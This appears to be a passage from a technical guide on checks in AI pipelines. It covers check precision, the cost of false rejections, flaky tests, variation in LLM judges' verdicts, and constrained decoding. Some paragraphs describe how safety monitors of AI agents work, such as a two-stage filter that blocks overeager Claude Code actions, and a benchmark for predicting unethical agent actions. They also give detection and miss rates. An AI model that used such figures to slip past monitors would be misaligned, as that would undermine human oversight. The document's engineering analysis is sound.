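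The unit being checked matters for invoices too. If one check examined the finished invoice instead of each step, about 4.9% of the items checked would be wrong, because an error at any of the five steps makes the whole invoice wrong. With the same detection and false rejection rates, the check's precision would be 48%. But no error could be caught until all five steps had run.

### Ways to raise precision

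Axelsson's calculation assumes that each alarm comes from one detector. A pipeline can require two checks to agree before it rejects an output. If both have the rates in the invoice example and err independently, each alarm multiplies the odds of an error by 18. Two alarms therefore raise the odds from 1:99 to 324:99, and precision rises from 15% with one check to 77% with two. Detection falls from 90% to 81%, because an error gets through if either check misses it.

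The gain disappears if both checks make the same mistakes. Raghav paired the leak detector with a second one that read the text of the same input, and halted the agent only when both flagged a call. With the same limit on false halts, the best pairing caught 9 of 38 leaking runs, while the first detector alone caught 10. At such a strict setting, the second detector missed most leaks, so requiring both to agree discarded correct warnings.

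More evidence can lower precision if a single sign of trouble is enough for a rejection. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could look references up, it flagged 43.1% of the genuine ones as fabricated, about 3.4 times its rate without lookups. Models with this access tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match, although each bibliographic database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues suggest treating a missing reference as evidence of fabrication only when the sources agree that it is missing.

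Another way to raise precision is to check only the risky cases, where errors are more common. Claude Code skips the model's review for actions such as reading files and editing files inside the project. *CURA* (2026) estimates the risk that an agent operating a computer will fail, and the fifth of runs it rated riskiest contained 52% of the failures. Suppose the invoice team could rank its outputs equally well. A check on the riskiest 2,000 would catch 47 errors and reject 97 correct outputs, for a precision of 32%, but another 48 errors would go unchecked. The 32% also assumes that the check wrongly rejects correct outputs at the same rate when they look risky. The hard negatives in Abbasi and colleagues' study suggest that the rate would be higher. If it were 10% on this fifth, precision would be 19%.

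A second stage re-examines only what the first has flagged, so a slow or expensive check runs on fewer outputs and starts from a much higher base rate of errors. In the invoice example, it would see 585 outputs a month instead of 10,000, and 15% of them would be wrong. Anthropic's check on Claude Code works this way, with a fast filter that errs toward blocking, after which the same model reasons at more length about the flagged actions. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage raises precision from 1% to 17%. Both stages receive the same input apart from the final instruction, so more careful reading of the same evidence can remove false rejections, and Raghav's result doesn't generalize to every pair of checks.

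Kim and colleagues built a cascade in which a rule-based tool handles the clear cases and passes only uncertain references to a language model. The best version caught 99.0% of fabricated references and flagged 3.7% of genuine ones. If 2% of references are fabricated, 35% of those it flags would be fabricated, compared with 16% for the best standalone tool unconnected to the benchmark. Kim and colleagues treat the cascade's results as an upper bound because they developed the rule-based tool together with the benchmark.

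### When a rejection is worth acting on

Precision measures how often a rejection is right. Whether to act on a rejection also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives the general rule of choosing the verdict with the lowest expected cost.

Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, cr the cost of rejecting a correct output and ca the cost of accepting a wrong one. Rejecting the output has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cr, and accepting it has an expected cost of p × ca. Rejection is cheaper when

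p > cr ÷ (cr + ca)

Suppose a false rejection costs $0.50 in model calls and delay, and an accepted error costs $200 because someone has to trace and recover a wrong payment. The threshold is 0.5 ÷ 200.5, or 0.25%. A rejected output in the invoice example has a 15% chance of being wrong, 60 times the threshold, so the pipeline should act on the rejection. An output that passes has a 0.11% chance, below the threshold, so the pipeline should accept it. At these costs, acting on rejections would still be worthwhile if the check rejected almost 400 correct outputs for each wrong one.

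Precision matters little here because false rejections cost far less than missed errors. In one month, the 495 false rejections at one step cost about $250, while the 90 errors caught would have cost $18,000. Even a change that eliminated every false rejection would lose money if it let two more errors through. Requiring two independent checks to agree would raise precision to 77% but miss nine more errors, which would cost $1,800. Checking only the riskiest fifth would miss about 43 more, which would cost about $8,600.

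Different costs reverse the conclusion. Suppose an accountant reviews each rejected output at a cost of $15, and an undetected error costs $40 to correct later. If p is the probability that an output is wrong, accepting it has an expected cost of p × $40, so rejecting it is worthwhile only when p exceeds 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5%. The same check has a precision of 15%, so its rejections are not worth acting on. They would be if its false rejection rate were 0.5%.

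The harm from a false rejection depends largely on what happens next. When the check blocks an action, Claude Code normally gives the agent the reason and lets it try another approach. Anthropic reports that a false positive therefore leads to a single retry, and that ending the session each time would be a serious problem for long tasks. A false flag on a reference does much more harm because a named author is accused of fabrication, so Kim and colleagues recommend that a person review every flag.

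Ranking checks by precision can also favor one that misses too many errors. Among the tools Kim and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of fabricated references and flagged 5.0% of genuine ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% and flagged 15.4%. If 2% of references are fabricated, Gemini's precision is 16% and Opus's is 11%. But in 10,000 references, Opus finds 86 more fabrications and raises 1,019 more false flags. It is the better choice if missing a fabrication is worse than raising about twelve false flags. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions by an agent, calls a monitor informative only if its precision is at least 70% when 8% of cases are unethical. A fixed threshold like this helps compare monitors, but it can't determine whether a particular one is worth using.

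Elkan's rule requires an estimate of p, which means auditing a sample of passed outputs as well as rejected ones. The calculation for the invoices also assumes that rejecting a wrong output prevents the loss, which isn't true if the retry produces the same error. And the cost of each false rejection may rise as there are more of them. Axelsson's security officer could easily dismiss one false alarm a day, but a hundred would take up the day, or the officer would start ignoring all alarms.

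A check can be worthwhile on average and still contain a bad rule. Suppose 300 of the 495 false rejections come from a single length limit. They cost $150 a month, so the limit pays for itself only if it catches at least three errors every four months that the other rules would miss. If it catches none, the team should loosen or remove it, even though the check as a whole saves far more than it costs.

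## Checks that give different verdicts on the same case

The calculations so far assume that a check always gives the same verdict on the same output, but some checks don't. A model acting as judge may reject a draft payment and then accept the identical draft a minute later. Software engineers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same version of the code. Likewise, a runtime check is flaky if its verdict can change when nothing relevant has changed.

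Even a reliable check can give different verdicts on the same case. Suppose an invoice fails the check on supplier identification on Monday and passes on Tuesday. The judge may have given different verdicts on the same identifier. Or the model may have produced a wrong identifier on Monday and the right one on Tuesday, and the check judged both correctly. There may also be a real but intermittent fault, such as a supplier database that returns outdated records when it is busy.

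An engineer who has stored the output can rerun the check on it. If the verdict changes, the check is flaky. If the verdict stays the same but fresh outputs for the same invoice get different verdicts, the variation comes from the model or its tools. Intermittent faults are harder to identify because they can vanish on a second attempt, just as spurious failures do. Finding one usually requires a record of what each tool returned.

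A narrow limit can make a consistent check look flaky. If a model's notes usually run to about 250 characters and the limit is 250, the same task will pass on some runs and fail on others. Ordinary software has the same problem. *A Large Language Model Approach to Identify Flakiness in C++ Projects* (2024) lists "too restrictive range" among the known causes of flaky tests.

### Flaky tests in ordinary software

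Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, searched the change histories of the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects for messages containing "intermit" or "flak". They examined 201 changes from 51 projects that had probably fixed a flaky test, and could classify the cause in 161. In 74 cases, the test did not wait properly for something it had started. Another 32 involved different timing problems between parts of a program running at once, and 19 depended on the order in which the tests ran. One test for the HBase database started a server, paused for two seconds and then checked that the server was online, so it failed whenever the server was slow. The developers made the test wait for the server's response instead.

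Some flaky tests had found real bugs. In 24% of the fixes, developers changed the program under test, and 94% of those changes fixed a bug in it. Deleting every flaky test would have hidden these bugs.

Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reports that about 1.5% of test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. This figure is so much higher than 1.5% partly because few code changes break anything.

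Google's engineers could mark a test as flaky, and the system then reported a failure only after the test had failed three times in a row. If a change really broke a 15-minute test, the author of the change had to wait 45 minutes to find out. Another tool quarantined the flakiest tests so that they could no longer block a change, and filed bug reports for developers to fix them. Micco warns that quarantine could easily mask a real bug. When a reader asked how many flaky results came from real bugs, Micco replied that Google kept no accurate count.

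Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) starts from the premise that every test is flaky to some degree, and estimates how flaky each one is from its recent results. The model has two unknowns. One is the probability b that something is really wrong, in which case the test always fails. The other is the probability f that the test fails although nothing is wrong, and this is the flakiness score. The probability of two failures in a row is then

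b + (1 − b) × f²

If b is 2% and f is 10%, a single failure has a 17% chance of being real. The chance rises to 67% after a second failure and 95% after a third. The model can also be used to identify a reliable test that failed many times during an outage, because its failures come in unbroken runs. But it counts any failure as flakiness if the test could pass on a retry, so a real intermittent fault only raises the test's score.

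Flaky tests take up developers' time as well as causing missed bugs. In *Cost of Flaky Tests in Continuous Integration*, Leinen, Elsner and colleagues (2024) studied a product with about 30 developers at the software company CQSE. Flaky tests took up at least 2.5% of the developers' time, mostly for investigating failures (1.1%) and repairing tests (1.3%). Rerunning a failed test cost 0.02 cents, while investigating a failed pipeline cost $5.67 at an assumed rate of $150 an hour. CQSE therefore raised the limit on automatic reruns from one to five. Rerunning a model judge costs more than rerunning a test, but in the shop experiment it cost less than one cent per run, still much less than paying a person to investigate.

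### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical replies.

Language models often give different replies to the same request, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that an open model gave 80 different replies to 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman at this setting. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

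The variation starts with rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Other people's traffic can therefore shift a token's probability very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the random sampling of tokens.

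When the researchers made the additions follow the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. But in a separate test, their best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a similar mode in the serving program SGLang. *LLM-42* (2026) shows that one request for repeatable output can force a whole batch onto the slower method, which reduced throughput by 56% in one test. It suggests that this is why few production systems use the method.

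Caching also causes variation. Servers save intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later request begins the same way. This suits agents, which resend their whole history at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measures the effect on 80 multi-step tool-use tasks, with requests sent one at a time so that batching could not affect the results. Repeated runs without reuse matched exactly in all ten configurations. With reuse, a small model's run differed from the recomputed version in 37.4% of tasks when its weights had 16-bit precision and in 82.5% at four-bit precision. On separate mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

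Providers also change the models themselves. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had two successive versions of Claude Sonnet judge the same answers from ten models. On one benchmark, the two versions disagreed about which model was better in about 5 of the 45 pairs. A pipeline that moved from one version to the other without notice would get different verdicts even though its own code hadn't changed. Requesting a fixed version prevents this only until the provider withdraws it, as happened to an older Gemini model during Ayyagari's study.

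### How often judges reverse their verdicts

Ayyagari's main experiment kept the answers and the judge's version fixed. Four judges at temperature zero compared each answer with a reference answer ten times. The flip rate, the share of pairs of runs that gave different verdicts, ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least consistent judge, and was about 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most verdicts never changed, but in the cases where Gemini's verdict varied across the ten runs, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

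Flips concentrate on close calls. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation barely affects token probabilities near 0 or 1 but has a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A judge's flip rate therefore depends on how many of its cases are close. Haiku's flip rate was 2.9% in a pilot that compared two Gemini models, over twenty times its rate in the main experiment, although the reply format also differed.

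Judges vary more at ordinary temperatures. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare closely matched answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The median question had a rate of 4% to 6%, but eight of the 29 exceeded 20% for each judge. Yagubyan also randomized the order of the answers, so some flips may reflect a preference for whichever came first. The judges in both studies chose between two answers, so their flip rates may not apply to a runtime judge that passes or fails a single output.

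A judge can also be consistent without being reliable. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the small model Qwen 3 8B matched its own majority verdict in 98.7% of repeated runs on one benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 98.6%. But swapping the order of the two answers changed Qwen's verdict on 36.7% of items and Opus's on 2.2%. A team that only repeated identical requests would have rated the two judges equally dependable.

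### The arithmetic of reruns

Suppose a pipeline run includes 100 checks and each fails spuriously 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one spurious failure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If the program reruns each failed check and acts only on two failures in a row, the spurious failure rate per check falls to 0.04%, and only 4% of runs have a spurious failure. The reruns add about two checks per 100.

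The same rule makes intermittent faults harder to catch. A fault that shows in 30% of runs has a 30% chance of failing a single check but only a 9% chance of failing twice in a row. With Google's rule of three failures, the chance is 2.7%. In a test suite the fault stays in the code, so the rule of two mainly delays its discovery, from about three runs to about eleven on average. A runtime check often has only one chance to catch the fault, because the pipeline acts on the output as soon as it passes.

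These figures assume that failures are independent. Leinen and colleagues used the same assumption to calculate that 67% of CQSE's pipelines would have failed spuriously without reruns. The actual figure was 52%, and they attribute the gap to the assumption. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry and Kapfhammer, 2025) found that 75% of 810 flaky tests belonged to groups that tended to fail together, mainly because of network problems and unstable outside services.

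Such causes can also make an immediate rerun fail, since a service that is down will probably still be down a second later. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) identified 35,634 flaky builds (automated runs that compile and test a program) in open-source Java projects. In 10,406 of them, or 29%, the outcome did not change until at least the second rerun. Waiting before the rerun may help with an outage.

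Rerunning a model judge removes only the errors that vary between runs. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct invoices. If its errors are independent from run to run, requiring two rejections in a row cuts the rate to 0.25%. But if it always rejects 4% of correct invoices because they look unusual, and rejects another 2% half the time, the rate on a single run is still 5%, and requiring two rejections cuts it only to 4.5%. The measured figures seem closer to the second case. The judge in the shop experiment rejected 17% of correct runs, well above the flip rates Ayyagari found, although the judges and tasks were different. Rerunning code that applies a fixed rule changes nothing, so the identifier `888_7th_avenue` fails every time.

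### Voting, sequential tests and pass rates

Under k-of-n voting, the program runs a check up to n times and rejects the output if at least k runs fail. Voting can reject a wrong output that passes the first run, whereas rerunning only failed checks cannot. The table compares several rules for 100 independent checks that each raise a false alarm 2% of the time.

| Rule for rejecting | Pipeline runs with a spurious failure | Chance of catching a fault that shows 30% of the time | Chance of catching a fault that shows 90% of the time |
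|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 87% | 30% | 90% |
| Two failures in a row | 4% | 9% | 81% |
| Three failures in a row | 0.1% | 3% | 73% |
| Two of three | 11% | 22% | 97% |
| Three of five | 0.8% | 16% | 99% |

In every column, three-of-five voting beats requiring two failures in a row, but it needs about 306 check runs instead of 102, even if the program stops as soon as the result is certain. The extra runs hardly matter for a format check, but they triple the cost of a judge.

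Close cases need many more votes than the average flip rate suggests. If a judge gave its majority verdict 86.4% of the time on every question, a vote of three would match that verdict about 95% of the time. Yagubyan's judges had that average but needed 11 votes, because their verdicts on some questions were split almost evenly. On a question that splits 60 to 40, even 11 votes recover the majority verdict only 75% of the time. The majority verdict may also be wrong, so extra votes on such a question improve consistency rather than accuracy.

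A sequential test continues until the evidence is strong enough to decide, rather than for a fixed number of runs. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method in the 1940s. Suppose a team wants to know whether an agent succeeds 95% of the time, which is acceptable, or 80%, which is not. A failure is four times as likely at the worse rate (20% ÷ 5%), and a success is 0.84 times as likely (80% ÷ 95%). The team multiplies these factors together after each run. It rejects the agent if the product reaches 19 and accepts it if the product falls to 1/19, which keeps the chance of each kind of error to roughly 5%. Three failures within the first ten runs are enough to reject, and 18 successes in a row are enough to accept. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 50 for the same error rates.

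A team can also replace the requirement that a task pass once with a required pass rate and a confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the results. If an agent passes 93 of 100 runs, the 95% interval is about 86% to 97%. A test that required at least 95 passes would fail this agent, although its true pass rate could well be 95% or higher. A better rule is to fail the agent only when the whole interval is below the target. Where missing a fault would be serious, the team can instead require the whole interval to be above the target, but this takes many runs. Even after 20 passes in 20 runs, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above 86%. Concluding that it is above 95% takes 59 passes without a failure.

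Sequential tests and pass rates suit decisions about an agent or a check, such as whether to release a new version, but they can't show whether a particular invoice is correct.

### How far the analogy with flaky tests goes

The engineers at Google and CQSE treat a flaky test as a defect, and they can often find the missing wait and add it. Some flaky runtime checks have equally ordinary faults. For example, Dip and colleagues' count check can fail on a correctly working service if someone adds a record between two of its three queries. Repeating all three queries would usually clear the false rejection.

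Variation in a model's verdicts can't be repaired this way. Fixing the model version and setting the temperature to zero reduce it, and slower serving methods can make a judge repeat its verdict exactly. But a repeatable verdict on a close case can still depend on details that shouldn't matter. When Yagubyan reworded the judges' instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. *Your flaky test is a hypothesis test* argues that even for many ordinary tests, engineers should treat failures as a rate to estimate rather than a bug to fix. That advice fits model judges better than the tests in Luo and colleagues' study, most of which were flaky because of a definite cause that developers could remove.

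Quarantine works poorly for judges for the same reason. A quarantined test is supposed to return once someone has fixed it, and other tests and reviewers still examine the code in the meantime, whereas a quarantined judge might never return and may have been the only check on its step's outputs. Quarantine also discards the judge's consistent verdicts. In Ayyagari's first pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 40 of 50 prompts. A pipeline could call such a judge several times, act on unanimous verdicts and send split ones to a person.

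Statistical thresholds transfer well because they don't assume that the failure rate can reach zero. Facebook compares each test with the simplest possible test in the same framework to decide when further repairs are pointless. In some frameworks that test whole applications, even the simplest test fails about 10% of the time. A team can get a similar baseline for a judge by regularly resubmitting a fixed set of stored outputs with known answers. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge and a confidence interval for the flip rate. If the judge starts rejecting more of the stored correct outputs, the judge or the software serving it has changed. If its verdicts on the stored set stay the same while rejections of live outputs rise, the cause is more likely to be the agent, its tools or the invoices it receives.

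## Output formats imposed during generation

The checks described so far examine an output after the model has written it. Constrained decoding imposes the format during generation, by blocking at each step the tokens that would break it. It would have prevented the code fences in Verma's pipeline and the retries they set off. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether it also makes the answers worse.

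### How the mask works

The program starts from a grammar, a formal description of every permitted output, which it can derive from a JSON schema. In the version that *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes, a parser reads the text written so far and returns the tokens that may come next. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is the mask. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, which is renormalization. If α is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens, then for each of them

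new probability = old probability ÷ α

Suppose an invoice's total must be a number. After `"total": `, the model assigns a 70% probability to a quotation mark, which would begin a string such as "$1,200". It assigns 24% to the digit 1 and 6% to other digits. The mask removes the quotation mark, so α is 30%, and the probability of the digit 1 rises from 24% to 80%.

The mask itself can add little delay. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, timed two common programs. XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds per schema on average and slowed four of the five models by 9% to 13%.

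The alternative is to describe the format in the prompt and check the finished output. The model can then break the format, and each violation requires a retry, but the violation is visible. A mask prevents nearly all format failures, except outputs cut off by a length limit.

### Why masking distorts the model's choices

The mask removes a token only if no valid output could follow it, regardless of how likely the model is to write any of the valid outputs that remain. Suppose an account field permits only "office rent" and "furniture", and the model is about to write "office furniture" for an invoice for desks. The mask allows "office" because it begins a permitted value. After that, only "rent" can follow, so the desks are recorded as rent.

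*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes strings of five binary digits, with all 32 strings equally likely. The grammar permits only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. Both digits are valid at the first step, so the mask changes nothing and the model writes 0 half the time. After a first 0, the mask allows only more zeros, so the model produces 00000 half the time. If the program instead discarded invalid strings and retried until it got a valid one, all 17 valid strings would be equally likely.

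| Method | Chance of 00000 | Chance of 10000 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no constraint | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Mask | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| Discard invalid strings and retry until one is valid | 1/17 | 1/17 |

The last row is the undistorted result, which *AdapTrack* (2025) defines as keeping the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid outputs the same as in the unconstrained model. To achieve this with a mask, the program would have to weight each token by the chance that the model will go on to complete a valid output, and calculating that chance exactly takes too much computation. In tests by Özgü and colleagues, one method that approximates it by repeated sampling ran up to 20 times slower than plain masking. Their own method uses a small trained model to estimate the correction from the parser's state. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking and cut the distortion to between a quarter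 and a fifth on average, on grammars for database queries and for formulas about binary numbers.

A mask can also block the tokens a model would normally use to write a valid answer, because tokens often span the boundaries between a grammar's symbols. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this can significantly reduce accuracy. These effects show that a mask can do harm, but not how much harm it does on ordinary tasks.

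### The first experiments and the reply

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared plain-language answers with three ways of getting structured ones. The loosest had the model answer in plain language and then convert its answer. A stricter one described the format in the prompt. The strictest was usually JSON mode, a provider setting for producing valid JSON. The reasoning tasks were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects as people swap them.

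Stricter formats generally gave worse results on these tasks. GPT-4o mini solved 94.6% of the mathematics problems in plain language and 87.0% in JSON mode. A newer setting that enforces a full schema reached 91.7%, and on the letters task it scored 86.1%, compared with 83.1% for plain language. On classification tasks, though, JSON mode often matched or beat the alternatives, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

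Part of the damage came from field order. On the letters task, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning. A model generates text in order, so reasoning that follows the answer can't improve it.

The company .txt, which develops Outlines, published a reply in November 2024. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that Tam and colleagues had used different prompts for the structured and unstructured answers. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or giving the schema. Kurt also argued that JSON mode is not the same thing as constrained decoding. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with structure on all three tasks:

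| Task | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

The company has a commercial interest in the result, and the differences are small. Four percentage points on the 150-question letters task is six answers. The reruns are evidence that the original losses depended on the prompts, and weaker evidence that structure improves reasoning.

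Kurt also showed how much the scores depended on the method used to extract the answers. In one set of plain-language replies that Tam and colleagues had recorded, a strict text pattern found the right answer in 35% of replies, the model they used for extraction in 57%, and a few looser patterns in 61%. The strict pattern had rejected replies such as "The answer is AAA R."

### Separating the request from the enforcement

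In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the "format tax", the accuracy a model loses when it answers in a required format instead of free form. They tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. To separate the two possible causes, they gave a model the same prompt with and without a mask that enforced the format. Any loss without the mask must come from the request for a format, and any further loss with the mask comes from enforcing it.

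Six of the models were open-weight (anyone can download them). On the three reasoning tasks, their formatted answers were compared with free-form answers 144 times, half of them with a mask. The difference was statistically significant in 76 comparisons, and in 72 of those the formatted answers were less accurate. Requesting a format without a mask lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The mask raised the share of replies in the correct format from 55.7% to 92.2%. Accuracy, counting right answers in any format, was 61.5% in free form, 57.3% with the request alone and 55.7% with the mask.

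Some of the apparent loss came from false rejections by the scoring program. A rule-based scorer measured an average loss of 10.1 points in mathematics, but it missed many correct answers inside format markup. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model judge, the measured loss fell to 6.6 points.

The reason a mere format request lowers accuracy is less certain. Structured replies were shorter than free-form ones in 71% of cases, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most, in either direction. This fits the idea that a format request shortens the model's working, though the correlation doesn't prove it.

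Requesting a format in the prompt barely lowered the accuracy of three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano), and two of them improved on the logic puzzles. But enforcing the format hurt GPT-5.4 nano badly in every format except JSON. In mathematics, its accuracy fell by 2.7 points when the prompt requested XML and by 59.4 when a grammar enforced it. Instead of calculating, it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the same prompt and grammar, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for enforced JSON only. The average loss of 1.6 points from the decoder is therefore a poor guide to the loss for a particular model and format.

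Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, reached the opposite conclusion about the main cause. On the same collection of competition problems, describing the format in the prompt lowered the scores of six open models by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28. They attribute this to low values of α. A model that would normally begin with "Ok" assigns little probability to an opening brace, and each forced token moves it further from text it would normally write. In their example, a model asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 answers 27, the result of the first step (81 ÷ 3), instead of 14.

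The schema in that example has only an answer field, while the formats in *The Format Tax* had a place for reasoning before the answer. This difference may explain much of the disagreement. A model can ignore a prompt's request for an answer-only format and work through the problem anyway, but a mask that enforces the format prevents this.

Both groups found that reasoning first and formatting second helps, though they disagree about the cause. Reddy and colleagues had the model write an unconstrained draft, then generate the structured answer with the draft in its context. Average accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.5% across six models and four sets of problems. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, having the model answer freely and reformat its answer in a second call significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad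 before giving a structured answer improved results in 43 and worsened them in 11. Both methods recovered most of the loss on reasoning tasks, but the scratchpad did not help with writing. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens.

### Wrong answers in a valid schema

A mask can also make errors harder to notice. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop, on arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. The main experiment produced 15,000 outputs. Ray compared JSON requested in the prompt with an enforced schema with only an answer field, and counted outputs that satisfied the schema but gave a wrong answer.

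| | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | 0.0% |

The share of usable correct answers hardly changed. If badly formatted answers also count, 19.7% were correct when the format was only requested. A format check would have rejected 38.5% of the outputs in that case, most of them wrong. When the format was enforced, the check would have rejected almost none, so nearly all the wrong answers would have gone on to the next step. The tasks were close to the limit of what these models could do, so the proportions would be different for a capable model.

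In a more practical test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries. All the entries were valid with or without an enforced schema, but 91.5% were correct without enforcement and 48.0% with it. In one case, a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes. Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong, which suggests a problem specific to that field rather than a general weakening of the model's reasoning. One of the three models in the main experiment, SmolLM2, became more accurate with enforcement because it was poor at writing JSON unaided. Its results also depended on which serving program Ray used.

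Constraints helped Chavan's small models. The 14 tasks were mostly filling in forms, extracting data and calling tools, which need less reasoning than Ray's tasks. With constraints enforced, all five models produced 100% valid outputs, and accuracy improved for the four that had made errors. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", and the mask made them write numbers, which were correct. This agrees with *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), which found that constraints matched to the task help small models more than large ones.

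Other errors remained in Chavan's tests. One task required a web search followed by an email. The smallest model called only the search tool, and the schema accepted this because it required only at least one call. Another model made both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." That model received full marks because the score for the task depended only on whether each parameter was present.

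### When a mask cannot reduce accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that, under certain conditions, a mask can't make the correct answer less likely. Hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, and apply the mask only to the final answer. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With the mask, the program divides each of these by the α for that step, so for an answer of T tokens

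probability with mask = probability without mask ÷ (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

Every α is at most 1, so the division can't make the result smaller. If the model gave any probability to a forbidden token along the way, the correct answer becomes more likely. The proof requires the constraint to permit every token of the correct answer.

This is compatible with the distortion in the binary strings. The mask left the probability of 10000 at 1/32, the same as in one unconstrained attempt, but discarding invalid strings and retrying would have raised it to 1/17. The theorem compares masking with a single unconstrained attempt, so it doesn't show that masking is better than checking and retrying.

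In experiments with eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when both used the same prompt and expected format. Enforcing the format alone often added little. Adding a fact about the answer to the constraint, such as that it must have exactly four letters, raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points. In one case, the model's reasoning correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but it answered "oya" without the constraint and "oyaa" with it.

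Some of the largest gains from the mask were due to strict scoring. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on the school mathematics problems when it wrote JSON without the mask and 86.7% with it. Only 0.2% of its unmasked replies passed the parser, which rejected deviations such as JSON inside a code fence. A more tolerant parser might have recovered many of the rejected answers without a mask.

The proof's first premise fails when the schema excludes the correct answer. Suppose every invoice record must contain an order number, and an invoice arrives without one. The correct entry is "none", but the mask forbids it, so the model has to invent a number or copy one from elsewhere on the page. If the program checked the record after generation instead, "none" would be rejected, but the failure would at least be visible. A rule that identifiers cannot start with a digit causes the same problem, because the mask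 would prevent the model from writing `888_7th_avenue` without ensuring that it writes a suitable alternative.

The premise can also fail because of formatting alone. The proof treats one exact sequence of tokens as correct. If a pipeline would accept an answer in a code fence but the mask forbids fences, the mask removes some acceptable outputs and the guarantee no longer applies. Nguyen and colleagues say the schema must permit the fence in that case.

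Such a conflict reduced accuracy by 6 to 9 points in an experiment with film reviews. The prompt asked four models to label each review "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask permitted only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad", even though these could express the same judgments.

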